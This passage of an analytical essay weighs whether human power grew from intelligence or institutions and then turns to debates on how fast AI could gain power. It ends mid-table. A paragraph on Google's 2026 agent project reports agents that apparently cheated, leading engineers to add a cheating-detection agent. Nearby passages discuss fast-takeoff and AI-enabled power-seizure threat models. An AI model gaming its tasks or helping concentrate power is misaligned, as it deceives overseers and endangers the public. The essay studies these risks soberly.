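Schooling also leaves physical traces in the brain. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had learned to read as children, some as adults and some not at all. Written words strongly activated a small area on the underside of the left half of the brain in good readers. In people who could not read, that area responded to things such as faces and objects but hardly to writing. Readers' brains also responded differently to speech.

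People who had learned to read as adults showed most of the same changes, so the brain can reorganise for reading even after childhood. Readers and non-readers also differ in other ways, including income and health, but the brain's response to writing was stronger in better readers, which suggests that reading caused the changes.

This area can't have evolved for reading, because writing is little more than five thousand years old and until recently most people's ancestors could not read. Each person who learns to read adapts a part of the brain that evolved to recognise other things. So if two people were born with identical brains and only one learned to read, their brains would be measurably different by adulthood.

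### General ability, or practice at tests?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a single statistical factor, *g*, which many treat as a measure of general intelligence. If *g* had risen, scores should have improved most on the tests most closely related to it. If only certain skills had improved, the gains would have been more uneven across tests.

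In Louisville, gains on eight of the 11 parts of the test were either larger or smaller than a rise in *g* alone would predict. Over the decades, children gained most on a task that involves quickly copying symbols according to a code. Vocabulary scores, usually one of the best indicators of *g*, did not clearly rise.

Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because they think people have improved at particular tasks without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues disagree. They point out that a lack of iodine or a head injury also harms some abilities more than others, and nobody calls that damage hollow. They suggest that modern societies reward people for specialising, so some skills improve faster than others. If so, scores on different parts of the test should have become less closely related. Andrzejewski and colleagues found such a change in Austria, but it was so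 small that it could have been chance.

Researchers can't determine what rose unless they know that the test measured the same thing in both generations. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. It means that two people with the same ability should have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose a vocabulary test has ten words, two of which fell out of use between 1970 and 2010. People tested in 1970 have a 90 per cent chance of knowing each word, so they average 9 out of 10. People tested in 2010 have the same verbal ability and know the eight current words equally well, but they have only a 40 per cent chance of knowing each of the two old ones, so they average 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 8. Verbal ability seems to have fallen by a ninth, although only the language has changed. A researcher can detect this problem by taking people from both years who scored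 the same on the eight current words and checking whether they also scored the same on the two old ones.

French adults seemed to lose ground on a leading test between 1999 and 2009, but a reanalysis found that some questions had worked differently for the two groups, which left no evidence of a real decline. The Austrian gains are more secure because the test passed a check for this problem between 2011 and 2018, which many other tests do not. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* combines more than 3,000 changes in test scores from 1909 to 2025. It finds trends between −0.11 and +0.30 points a year, depending on the skill, but warns that the lack of invariance limits what anyone can conclude from them.

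Familiarity with tests probably explains part of the rise too. People who have sat dozens of exams know to guess when time is short and to accept a question's premises even if they seem silly. Kroupin and colleagues mention that unschooled people often do badly at logic puzzles but improve when the researcher sets the puzzle in an imaginary world. They could already reason from the premises but hadn't known that the researcher wanted them to.

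Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for the results of the Norwegian reform, since all the men had spent at least seven years at school. It also can't explain why a reader's brain responds to print. Schools almost certainly improve some real mental skills, whether or not they raise *g*. Engineers, clerks and officers depend on many of these skills, including reading, calculating and applying rules to new cases.

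### Schools came too late

Until very recently, most people did not go to school. England made attendance compulsory in 1880, about a century after its factories began using James Watt's steam engines. Around 1840, roughly half of English brides could not sign the marriage register. Worldwide, perhaps one adult in eight could read in 1820.

Much of the growth in human power happened before mass schooling, so schooling can't have caused that part. If the population was 4 million at the start of the Holocene, as in the earlier illustration, it had doubled nearly eight times by 1800, when it was about 900 million. Energy per head in the Western core had doubled nearly three times. Together that makes almost 11 of the 16.5 doublings in total energy since the Holocene began.

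Schooling for a few people is much older. The word lists among the first tablets from Uruk suggest that scribes were already training pupils, whose skills may have mattered a lot even though nearly everyone else was illiterate. Farming, crafts and trade must also have taught people new skills long before schools existed. Nobody gave intelligence tests before the twentieth century, so we can't measure how much any of this changed the way people thought. Today's unschooled herders are only a rough guide to how people thought in the past, because they live in the modern world and their ways of life have their own histories.

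Mass schooling could have contributed far more to growth after 1800, and especially after 1900, when energy per head in the Western core more than doubled. But growth also helped make mass schooling possible. Norway could keep every 15-year-old in a classroom only because it was rich enough to do without their labour and its government could pay for schools in hundreds of municipalities.

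## Does the record separate power from intelligence?

Inherited capacity changed far less during the Holocene than human power did, so changes in capacity can't explain most of the growth in power. Intelligence could still matter a great deal, because something that stays constant can have a large effect. Many writers therefore go too far when they conclude from the record that intelligence has little to do with power.

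Oxygen, for example, made up about 21 per cent of the air throughout the Holocene. Someone investigating a house fire therefore looks for something that changed, such as a lamp that was knocked over, instead of blaming oxygen. But the lamp could not have started the fire without oxygen, and the fire would have spread faster in air with much more of it. Intelligence could likewise have made the growth of human power possible and set its pace.

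### How much could a constant matter?

Suppose a society's knowledge grows by a steady percentage each year, at a rate that depends partly on people's inherited ability:

growth rate = c × a^m

Here a is ability, which is 1 for an average human, and c covers everything else, including institutions. The exponent m measures how much ability matters. If m is 0, ability makes no difference to growth, and if m is 1, doubling ability doubles the growth rate.

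Let c be 0.05 per cent a year. Over 10,000 years, human knowledge then grows 1.0005^10,000 = 148 times. This is true whatever m is, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Now imagine a species that is twice as able as humans and has the same c:

| m | Growth per year (per cent) | Humans after 10,000 years | Species twice as able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 148 times | 148 times |
| 1 | 0.10 for the abler species | 148 times | 22,000 times |
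| 2 | 0.20 for the abler species | 148 times | 476 million times |

An archaeologist who could study only humans would find the same growth in all three cases and so could not work out m. The comparison between North and South Korea has the same limitation.

The model probably exaggerates how much ability could matter over such a long time, because growth can run into limits. If Morris is right that no society without fossil fuels could get much above 30,000 kilocalories per head, faster learners would have reached that level sooner and then stayed there until they learned to use coal. But in a model like Kremer's, where growth leads to faster growth, a small advantage in ability can matter more than it does in this one.

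### Chimpanzees had the same ten thousand years

Chimpanzees lived through the same mild climate as humans and built no institutions. In *Harari vs. Henrich*, the philosopher Joseph Heath asks why chimpanzees don't have states, laws or armies if their politics is just like ours. His target is the primatologist Frans de Waal, who emphasised how much chimpanzees resemble people. Upbringing can't be the whole answer, because a newborn chimpanzee could not have grown up to be an ordinary citizen of Hamburg, while a newborn from Stellmoor probably could have.

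Large enough differences in inherited capacity therefore matter a great deal, but which capacity made the difference is less clear. Heath lists four things that set humans apart: intelligence, language, large-scale cooperation and culture that improves over time. The human lineage is too young for all four to have evolved separately, so theorists look for one small change that led to the rest. The traditional answer, which Yuval Noah Harari adopts in *Sapiens*, is that people became more intelligent first. Henrich argues that culture came first.

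On Henrich's account, the original change was in how children learn. A chimpanzee that watches another use a tool takes the general idea and works out the rest for itself, while human infants copy exactly what they see, including steps they don't understand. Because each generation can reproduce a procedure without knowing why it works, the procedure can become more complicated than anyone could have invented alone. Once there was more to learn, the benefits of larger brains outweighed their drawbacks. Heath finds this more plausible than the traditional view, because big brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, which seem like large drawbacks to accept for controlling fire and making a few stone tools. He also says that none of this is settled.

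A talent for copying is inherited, so the comparison with chimpanzees is evidence that inherited capacity matters. Reasoning ability could still matter less than people think.

The inherited difference need not have been very large. Suppose humans add 0.15 per cent to their knowledge each year and lose 0.10 per cent as people die without passing on what they know. The net gain of 0.05 per cent a year multiplies their knowledge by about 148 in ten thousand years. A species with 60 per cent of human ability would gain only 0.09 per cent a year. With the same rate of loss, it would never get beyond what each animal can work out for itself. Henrich's model of Tasmania has a similar threshold, but it depends on population size.

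Humans did not become dominant as soon as they crossed such a threshold. DeLong estimates that 75,000 years ago there were four other great apes and 40 elephants for every human. People already had large brains and a strong tendency to imitate, but he thinks an observer would have considered them a marginal species.

### Three views of intelligence and institutions

Scholars who agree on all this can still disagree about how individual intelligence relates to the power of societies. Most hold one of three views, each of which has supporters in the debate over AI.

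On the independence view, power depends very little on how clever individuals are. Henrich defends a version of this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). According to *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), he argues that humans dominate other animals because of the products of cumulative culture, not because individuals are smart. His best argument is that people can use, copy and slightly improve things that none of them understands. If he is right, making people cleverer without changing their culture should add little to their power, and clever people without the right culture should do badly, as Franklin's sailors did.

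The compounding view is that intelligence builds on itself through institutions. The economist Garett Jones argues that abler people create better governments and firms, which then make everyone more productive. A patent office, for example, is of little use without inventors, and they may achieve little without it. If this view is right, ability and institutions should strengthen each other, so the same increase in ability should add more power where institutions are good.

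On the collective view, institutions are themselves intelligent, so it is a mistake to contrast institutions with intelligence. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, write that political, legal and scientific institutions process information and help people make better decisions. DeLong's "anthology intelligence" is a similar idea. The best argument for the collective view is that groups can solve problems that none of their members could solve or even describe, as Hayek said of prices. If this view is right, changing a group's rules will change how well it solves problems even if its members stay the same, and members' individual test scores will be a poor guide to the group's performance.

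Henrich can hold both the independence view and the collective view because "intelligence" refers to individuals in one and groups in the other. But the collective view could become true by definition. If a society counts as intelligent because it succeeds, no evidence could show that power comes from anything else. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how well a group solves problems separately from how powerful it is. Gode and Sunder could do this because they knew the best possible result in each of their markets.

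### Do higher scorers earn more?

People in one country differ in ability but live under the same institutions, so comparing them provides a test that comparing whole populations can't. The Nordic countries are well suited to this because their armies have tested the abilities of most young men and their governments keep detailed earnings records.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men. Men with higher cognitive ability scores generally earned more, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

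The pattern is different in Finland and Norway. *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. The relationship between scores and earnings became steeper towards the top instead of levelling off. Terviö (2023) called the contrast with Sweden a mystery in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft that used only the Finnish data.

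Scores and earnings were also only loosely connected for individual men in Terviö's data. At each level of earnings in the lower half of the distribution, the middle half of scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations, or 22 points on an IQ scale. Even among the top 1 per cent of earners, the middle half spanned 0.9 standard deviations. The men took the test at about age 20 and Terviö measured their earnings from ages 35 to 45, so high pay can't have raised their scores, although a privileged childhood could have raised both.

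These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the independence view, because men who shared the same laws, schools and stock of knowledge did better on average if they scored higher. But a man's pay doesn't measure how much he adds to his society's power. If a clever lawyer wins a case that a less clever one would have lost, his client gains what the other side loses. The tests also measure cognitive ability after it has developed, so they don't show how much of the advantage is inborn.

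### Who becomes an inventor?

Inventions are a better measure of what someone contributes, because other people can use them. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues matched European patent applications to test scores and family records for about 350,000 Finnish men, of whom 4,754 were inventors. They used a test of visual patterns because schooling seems to affect it less than tests of words or arithmetic. The highest scorers were five to six times as likely to invent something as men who scored in the middle.

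Part of that gap might come from family background, since high scorers tend to have richer and better-educated parents. After allowing for the parents' income, occupation and education, Aghion and colleagues found that a score in the top 5 per cent still raised the chance of becoming an inventor by 3.5 percentage points, compared with a score a little below average. Having a father in the top 5 per cent of earners, rather than the lowest fifth, raised it by only 0.7 points. The effect of test scores also held up when they compared brothers close in age. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes their estimate that IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the variation their model explains, and parental education for 16 per cent. The model explains only part of the variation in who becomes an inventor.

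Exceptional ability matters, then, but most inventors don't have it. Men with scores in the top 5 per cent made up 19 per cent of inventors, so about four in five inventors scored lower. Inventors also rarely work alone. Patents in the Finnish data had two inventors on average, and one patent had 14, which fits the collective view.

Aghion and colleagues also found that a high score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by more if his father was rich. Finland charges no tuition fees, even at university, but many able boys from poorer homes still did not become inventors. The compounding view predicts this, because on that view ability is worth more in favourable surroundings.

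*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) extends this to differences between countries by studying the later careers of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets the same problems for teenagers from all over the world. Those who excelled were especially likely to make discoveries later. But contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 per cent less than equally talented contestants from rich ones, and received 56 per cent fewer citations, or about a third fewer per paper. Both talent and surroundings matter. Poorer countries have worse universities and less money as well as different institutions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of institutions alone.

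### Does a nation's average matter more than your own score?

Jones makes the boldest claim for the compounding view. *Hive Mind* (Jiménez, 2018), an interview with the same title as Jones's book, cites a 2008 work by Jones for the finding that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher wages for a person but 6 per cent higher output per head for a nation. At those rates, ten extra points would go with about 10 per cent higher wages for a person and 79 per cent higher output per head for a nation.

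Jones suggests several ways people might benefit from clever compatriots. High scorers save more, which pays for machines that everyone uses. They cooperate more readily, support policies that favour markets, and set habits that their neighbours copy. They also make fewer mistakes in work where one mistake can ruin the product. If making a computer chip takes 20 steps and workers get each step right 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of the chips will work. If they get each step right 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent will work, less than half as many.

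Jones's claim about cooperation seems to conflict with Heath's view that intelligence makes people better at taking advantage of others, but the two may have different kinds of games in mind. A clever player is more likely to notice that he can gain by cheating someone he meets only once, but also that he will lose the other's cooperation if they meet again. Jones's experiments used repeated games. People in large societies often deal with strangers only once, so intelligence may help them cooperate mainly where records, courts or reputations leave cheaters worse off later.

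Much of the evidence on national average IQs is poor. In 2002 the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published a database of national IQs that many later studies used, including work by Jones. Lynn called himself a "scientific racist". His figure for Somalia came from one study of children in a refugee camp, according to BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'*. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database* reports that the samples for some countries included too many children and people from rural areas. The statistician Jelte Wicherts says a later version inherited many of the flaws. The psychologist Rebecca Sear has listed 174 studies that rely on the database, and her complaints have led journals to retract two. In 2026 she called the newest version "not fit for purpose", according to Retraction Watch.

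Jones also uses results from international school exams, which have much better samples. But rich countries can afford better schools, food and medicine, so high scores can be a result of national wealth as well as a cause of it. Jones accepts this but denies that it fully explains the link. He points to laboratory experiments in which higher scorers are more willing to wait for a larger payment. That correlation doesn't show that raising a nation's scores would make it richer.

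There are other objections to the sixfold difference itself. In *Great Minds and Hive Minds*, Kling suspects that national average scores look more closely related to income than individual scores do because averaging cancels out individual luck. That could explain a stronger correlation, but it less clearly explains why each point goes with so much more income. In a review for Econlib, Bryan Caplan notes that test scores predict job performance better than they predict pay. If employers are reluctant to pay colleagues very differently, wages understate what able workers produce, and the real gap between the individual and national figures is smaller than sixfold.

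In *Hive Mind*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asks why wages don't already include the benefits that able people bring to those around them. If hiring someone makes her ten colleagues more productive, the firm should be willing to pay her more. Landlords could likewise charge less to tenants whom others want as neighbours. Hanson concludes that the benefits missing from wages probably come through government, where no employer can charge for them. If so, Jones's effect operates mainly through institutions.

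Even on Jones's figures, ability can't account for the largest differences in power. If each point raises output per head by 6 per cent, it would take a difference of 57 points to explain the 28-fold gap between the Koreas, and Jones names Korea as a case where institutions changed for reasons other than ability. On a high reading of the ancient DNA evidence, ability rose by 11 points, which would raise output per head 1.9-fold. Energy per head in the Western core rose 46-fold during the Holocene. Applying a modern estimate to Bronze Age farmers is rough at best, but the estimate would have to be far too low to change the conclusion.

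### Who designs institutions?

Intelligence would matter more if clever people designed good institutions in advance than if societies found them by accident. Henrich thinks that much of what people depend on arose without a designer. Nautilus quotes him as saying that cultural evolution can create "complex adaptive products" that nobody designed or understood before they emerged. Heath's example is the plough, which people improved gradually over a very long time rather than by meeting to invent a better one.

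A farmer can benefit from a better plough even if nobody else has one, but a rule against theft works only if other people enforce it. Some theorists say that gossip enforces the rule by ruining a thief's reputation. Heath replies that warning others also takes trouble, so people have a reason to leave it to someone else. Seeing that everyone would gain from a rule isn't enough to establish it.

Selection between groups could get round this problem. Children tend to copy successful people and the majority of their peers, so people within a group become alike while groups remain different. If one group happens to punish thieves and its neighbour doesn't, the first may grow faster or win more wars, and its customs will spread even if nobody understands why they work. Turchin's evidence that larger and more specialised states followed the spread of cavalry fits this account, though it doesn't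 show how any particular rule began.

Other institutions plainly had designers. The rulers of Qin chose to tax and conscript peasants directly, and Norway's parliament chose to keep children at school for nine years. The rulers of Kansai deliberately copied Chinese script and tax methods. Even the markets in which Gode and Sunder's random traders did so well had rules that people devised. A comment on Kling's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Transmission* says that markets are largely designed, because people need rules about what counts as property before they can trade it.

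Design and selection often work together. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 were able enough to produce a workable plan, but after nearly four months of argument they still missed a serious fault. Each elector had two votes and could not say which was for president. The fault became clear in 1800, when Thomas Jefferson tied with his own running mate, Aaron Burr, and Congress took 36 ballots to choose between them. An amendment fixed the rule in 1804.

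Henrich wants people to design systems in which different institutions compete, so that people can keep the ones that work and drop the rest. Kling answers that the market is already such a system. But a society can also compare hospitals, schools or voting rules without buying and selling them, provided someone decides what counts as success.

Ability may have come to matter more over time if people at first relied mostly on accidental improvements and later did more by deliberate research and reform. In the growth model, m could have been close to zero when farmers were slowly improving the plough and much higher once firms began to hire engineers. The Finnish patents come from the later period, so they may be a poor guide to why farming villages grew into states.

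## What does the record imply for how fast AI could gain power?

If ability matters more once people do research deliberately, it may matter most in AI research, where a better AI system can help develop the next one. Some researchers, citing human history, expect this loop to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or even weeks. Others also cite human history but expect AI to gain power gradually, as people did, because power depends on tools, knowledge and organisations that take time to build.

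### Content or design?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began the dispute in 2008 on a blog they shared, and continued it in a live debate in 2011. Yudkowsky said the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had, and Hanson disagreed. At the end of the debate, 33 audience members sided with Hanson and 32 with Yudkowsky.

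In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's summary of the argument, he says it depends on how much remains to be discovered about the architecture of thinking, meaning a mind's basic design. He contrasts architecture with content, the accumulated knowledge and skills that a mind draws on. For one team to take over the world, he thinks, something like this would have to happen:

1. The team discovers an insight so powerful that an AI built on it can find further insights faster than all the other teams combined.
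2. The AI uses each new insight to redesign itself, until it is extraordinarily good at thinking in general.
3. It then learns so quickly that, having started with almost no knowledge, it knows more than the rest of the world within a few weeks.

If each insight is small, rivals can keep up. Computer chips are much faster than brain cells, but that doesn't give the leading team an advantage over its rivals, because they have chips too.

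Yudkowsky thought powerful insights remained to be found, partly because humans had completely dominated chimpanzees and partly because the invention of science had sped up progress in many fields. Hanson attributes human dominance to culture, which gives little benefit until a species has enough of it. He thinks people had probably tried something like science many times before, and that it succeeded once enough of them could communicate. Neither of Hanson's explanations requires a large improvement in the design of brains.

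Hanson also argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that farming and industry sped up growth by helping improvements spread. He says that successes in AI had mostly followed cheaper hardware and the pooling of many small contributions. He cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who decided that his programs' main limitation was a lack of knowledge and then built Cyc, a system with a great deal of it. But Hanson admits that Cyc still didn't learn quickly.

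All the innovations in this history came from minds of much the same design, so they can't show how much a better-designed mind would add. A reader of Hanson's summary also pointed out that even if every insight is small, an AI researcher might have ten or a hundred times as many each week as the best human, which could give its owners a large lead.

### Is most intelligence outside the brain?

François Chollet made a similar argument about individual minds in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that a gifted person ten thousand years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few intellectual challenges. He concluded that human intelligence is mostly in books, computers, mathematics and science, so a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. He argued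 that civilisation might create superhuman AI, but that no single AI could then design a better one alone.

In his reply, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky accepts that minds depend on their surroundings but denies that this would limit AI to a human pace. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. An earlier version had learned from a large collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days. No person could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't surpass human science in the same way.

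But Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. Science often requires experiments on people or organisations, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They contrast the few hours a program took to master chess with the more than two decades it took to develop self-driving cars, which can't learn by crashing thousands of times on public roads. AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the cars took so long to develop because they learned inefficiently, and future AI may not. This is a fair point, although a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how the world looks and moves.

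Chollet also cited a theorem which says that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem, and inferred that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answered with an example about coins. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time. One rule for predicting it always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another, Laplace's rule, learns from the results:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

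After 7 heads in 98 flips, Laplace's rule gives 8/100, or 8 per cent, which is nearly right. The other rule still gives 73 per cent. Laplace's rule is more general because it also works for coins with other biases, although it does no better than guessing on a fair coin. People are more general still, because they can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people, because the real world contains patterns.

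Chollet noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are too alike for this to mean much, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans can't. Yudkowsky is right that the range of human ability doesn't set a limit for machines, but this doesn't show that a machine beyond that range would gain power quickly.

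Yudkowsky also used a chess match to argue that speech is a slow and inefficient way to combine brains. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum, with four chess masters to guide them. The match suggests that a group can waste most of its members' ability, and that AI systems with better ways to share thoughts would have a real advantage. It doesn't show that a great mind can do without accumulated knowledge, because Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents.

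Chollet was wrong to say that civilisation's ability to solve problems had grown only linearly. Yudkowsky pointed out that world output has grown exponentially. Morris estimates that energy use per head doubled far more often after 1800 than before, which also counts against Chollet's claim.

### Does power come from technology?

In the abstract of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that "intelligence" combines capability and power, which should be kept apart. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Over thousands of years, people have gained power by mastering tools, while their biology has stayed much the same. AI is another such tool, so it should increase the abilities of the people who use it.

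*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, explains why they expect this to be slow. AI changes the world only when people use it, and before that can happen, companies must turn a model's capabilities into reliable products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws may have to change. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. An AI that improves its own design doesn't remove obstacles like these. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

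In his reply for AI Futures Project, the writer Scott Alexander says that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly a technology spreads. Hospitals take years to approve a prediction tool, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. He expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. AI companies can use their own new models immediately because they face little regulation and already know how the models work.

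Alexander also argues that intelligence can be compared even though the concept is vague. Size is vague too, because a long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on what one measures, but a jumbo jet is definitely larger than a person. He thinks that if AI were far enough ahead of people, the definition of intelligence would matter as little as the definition of size does for the jet.

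Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for hospitals, schools and factories, where changing how people work takes time, and weaker for conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so they rely on stronger defences to limit that danger. The great Eurasian empires arose only centuries after cavalry appeared, but Kamehameha could use imported guns almost at once because he already had an army. Today's armed forces are likewise ready to use new weapons.

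### Can a society fit inside a machine?

Evans and colleagues argue that power will keep coming from groups. In their view, every earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new kind of social unit and did not depend on better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they want courts, markets and other institutions designed for these agents.

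The example of primates doesn't fit the argument well. Evans and colleagues base that example on the social brain hypothesis, which says that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. If that is right, primates did get better individual brains. The later examples fit better, since writing and law spread while inherited capacity changed little.

Their evidence that reasoning is social even inside one machine comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 8,262 problems to several AI models and studied the working each one wrote out before its answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which have had extra training in working through problems, asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views much more often than ordinary models did. This was true even when both kinds of model wrote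 about the same amount.

To test whether this conversational style helps, the team altered a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model did arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

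In another experiment, small models' output began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective, although the team rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Models first trained on conversations then improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

These results show that the conversational style can help a model reason, but "society" may be too strong a word for it. Another AI model estimated the number of voices in each piece of writing. When Kim and colleagues tested that model on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, it matched words to speakers with 82 per cent accuracy for two speakers and 69 per cent for four. Strengthening the conversational style also made the reasoning model check its work much more often, so a single reasoner that often stops to check itself might do as well as a debate.

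Even if the description is right, it doesn't support the conclusion that power will be widely spread. If a whole society can fit inside one model, a single company can own that society. Yudkowsky had made a related point in his reply to Chollet, that if a system pursues its goals coherently, it hardly matters whether it consists of a hundred agents or one.

### Does AI have to repeat ten thousand years?

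The strongest argument for a fast takeoff is that, even if people became powerful through knowledge and institutions, AI would not have to build these up as slowly as people did. An AI model begins with much of what people have written down. Once a model has learned a skill, its owner can copy the model in minutes, while a new surgeon or engineer takes decades to raise and train. The copies can also start working together immediately, in whatever organisation their owner or the AI itself chooses.

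The historical record gives this argument some support, because people adopt existing knowledge much faster than they create it. The Polar Inuit took up kayaks again as soon as migrants showed them how, and the rulers of Kansai imported a script and a tax system that had taken the Chinese many centuries to develop.

However, some knowledge is hard to copy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tool use and intelligence* suggests that whether AI could become dominant depends on how well it can use humanity's tools and knowledge, and that facts on Wikipedia are easier for it to use than unwritten know-how or tools that require a body. Similarly, after 1990, eastern Germany could adopt West German laws much faster than it could acquire experienced managers.

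*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises another objection. Human knowledge came from billions of people who observed, tested and refined it over thousands of years, and AI has now absorbed most of it. The paper concludes that more training on the same material will bring diminishing returns, and that no AI could produce as much new knowledge on its own. But many copies of an AI can also run experiments, write programs and learn from the results, as long as they have access to computers and laboratories.

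Teams of AI agents already exist. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92, supposedly from a single instruction. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues found that the instruction ran to thousands of lines, and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still thought the project added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. After agents seemed to cheat in an earlier run, Google's engineers added measures to stop them, including an agent that looked for cheating. The team thus had the roles, rules and enforcement that make an institution in North's sense, and people set them up much faster than any human society developed its courts.

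### Was the human jump a one-off?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first found it fairly convincing that AI would leap ahead because humans had. In a late 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said he had changed his mind after looking at the details. Human power grew suddenly partly because of a sharp cultural shift, which won't happen when people train AI. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, so they gained little until they had built up enough of their own. AI learns from human culture from the start. People will also do whatever AI can't yet do, so AI's effect on the world should grow more smoothly.

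Yudkowsky replied that complicated histories usually contain thresholds, so AI will probably have its own, even if nobody can predict what they will be. He also thought AI would grow faster than human groups did because its owners could run more of it, whereas people can't connect their brains. Ngo answered that it was hard to improve a finished model by giving it more computing power. That was true in 2021, but reasoning models now do better on many problems when they run for longer.

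Another reply to Ngo is that human power jumped more than once. Tens of thousands of years after people developed language and culture, farming societies and then states became far more powerful than their neighbours. If AI models start with human culture, they may skip the early jump but still have a later one, when enough capable agents begin to work together.

This is a good objection, and it fits the evidence that the growth of human power in the Holocene didn't depend on much better brains. But the later human jump took thousands of years, and nobody knows how much of that time was spent on things AI could skip, such as waiting for populations to grow. Farming may also have had to wait for a stable climate. The history gives a reason to expect more jumps, but it doesn't show how fast they would be.

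### How much can bottlenecks slow AI down?

Suppose AI does part of a job k times as fast as people, while the rest still takes as long as before. If h is the share of the original time taken by that slow part, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

With AI that works 1,000 times as fast as people, the results are:

| Share of the time that AI can't shorten | Speed-up of the whole job |
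|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 10 per cent | 10 times |
| 2 per cent | 48 times |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 times |

Yudkowsky's guess about AI research was close to the third row. He suggested that progress might be 50 times as fast if researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but couldn't do new physics or biology experiments any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow part to be much larger when AI is used outside the laboratory, because safety tests, legal changes and retraining take time. Both views could be right, since Yudkowsky was writing about improving AI and Narayanan and Kapoor about using it.

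The slow part may also shrink. Yudkowsky points out that people have often found ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of some material. But they haven't always found them quickly. Energy use per head stayed near Morris's limit for about seventeen centuries before people learned to power machines with coal.

Anyone seeking power over others has also needed people to cooperate. The rulers of Qin relied on soldiers to fight and officials to collect taxes, and would have had little power if these people had refused to obey. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a government which automated its main functions would need fewer people's consent to seize or keep power, and that a state with a modest military lead could turn it into a decisive one. The paper adds that this is less likely if AI capabilities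 spread widely or help defenders more than attackers.

### What happened in 2026?

The main writers in the dispute had said in advance what they expected:

| Who and when | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Hanson, 2011 | AI will improve mainly through more content and computing power. No team will go from tiny to dominant in weeks. |
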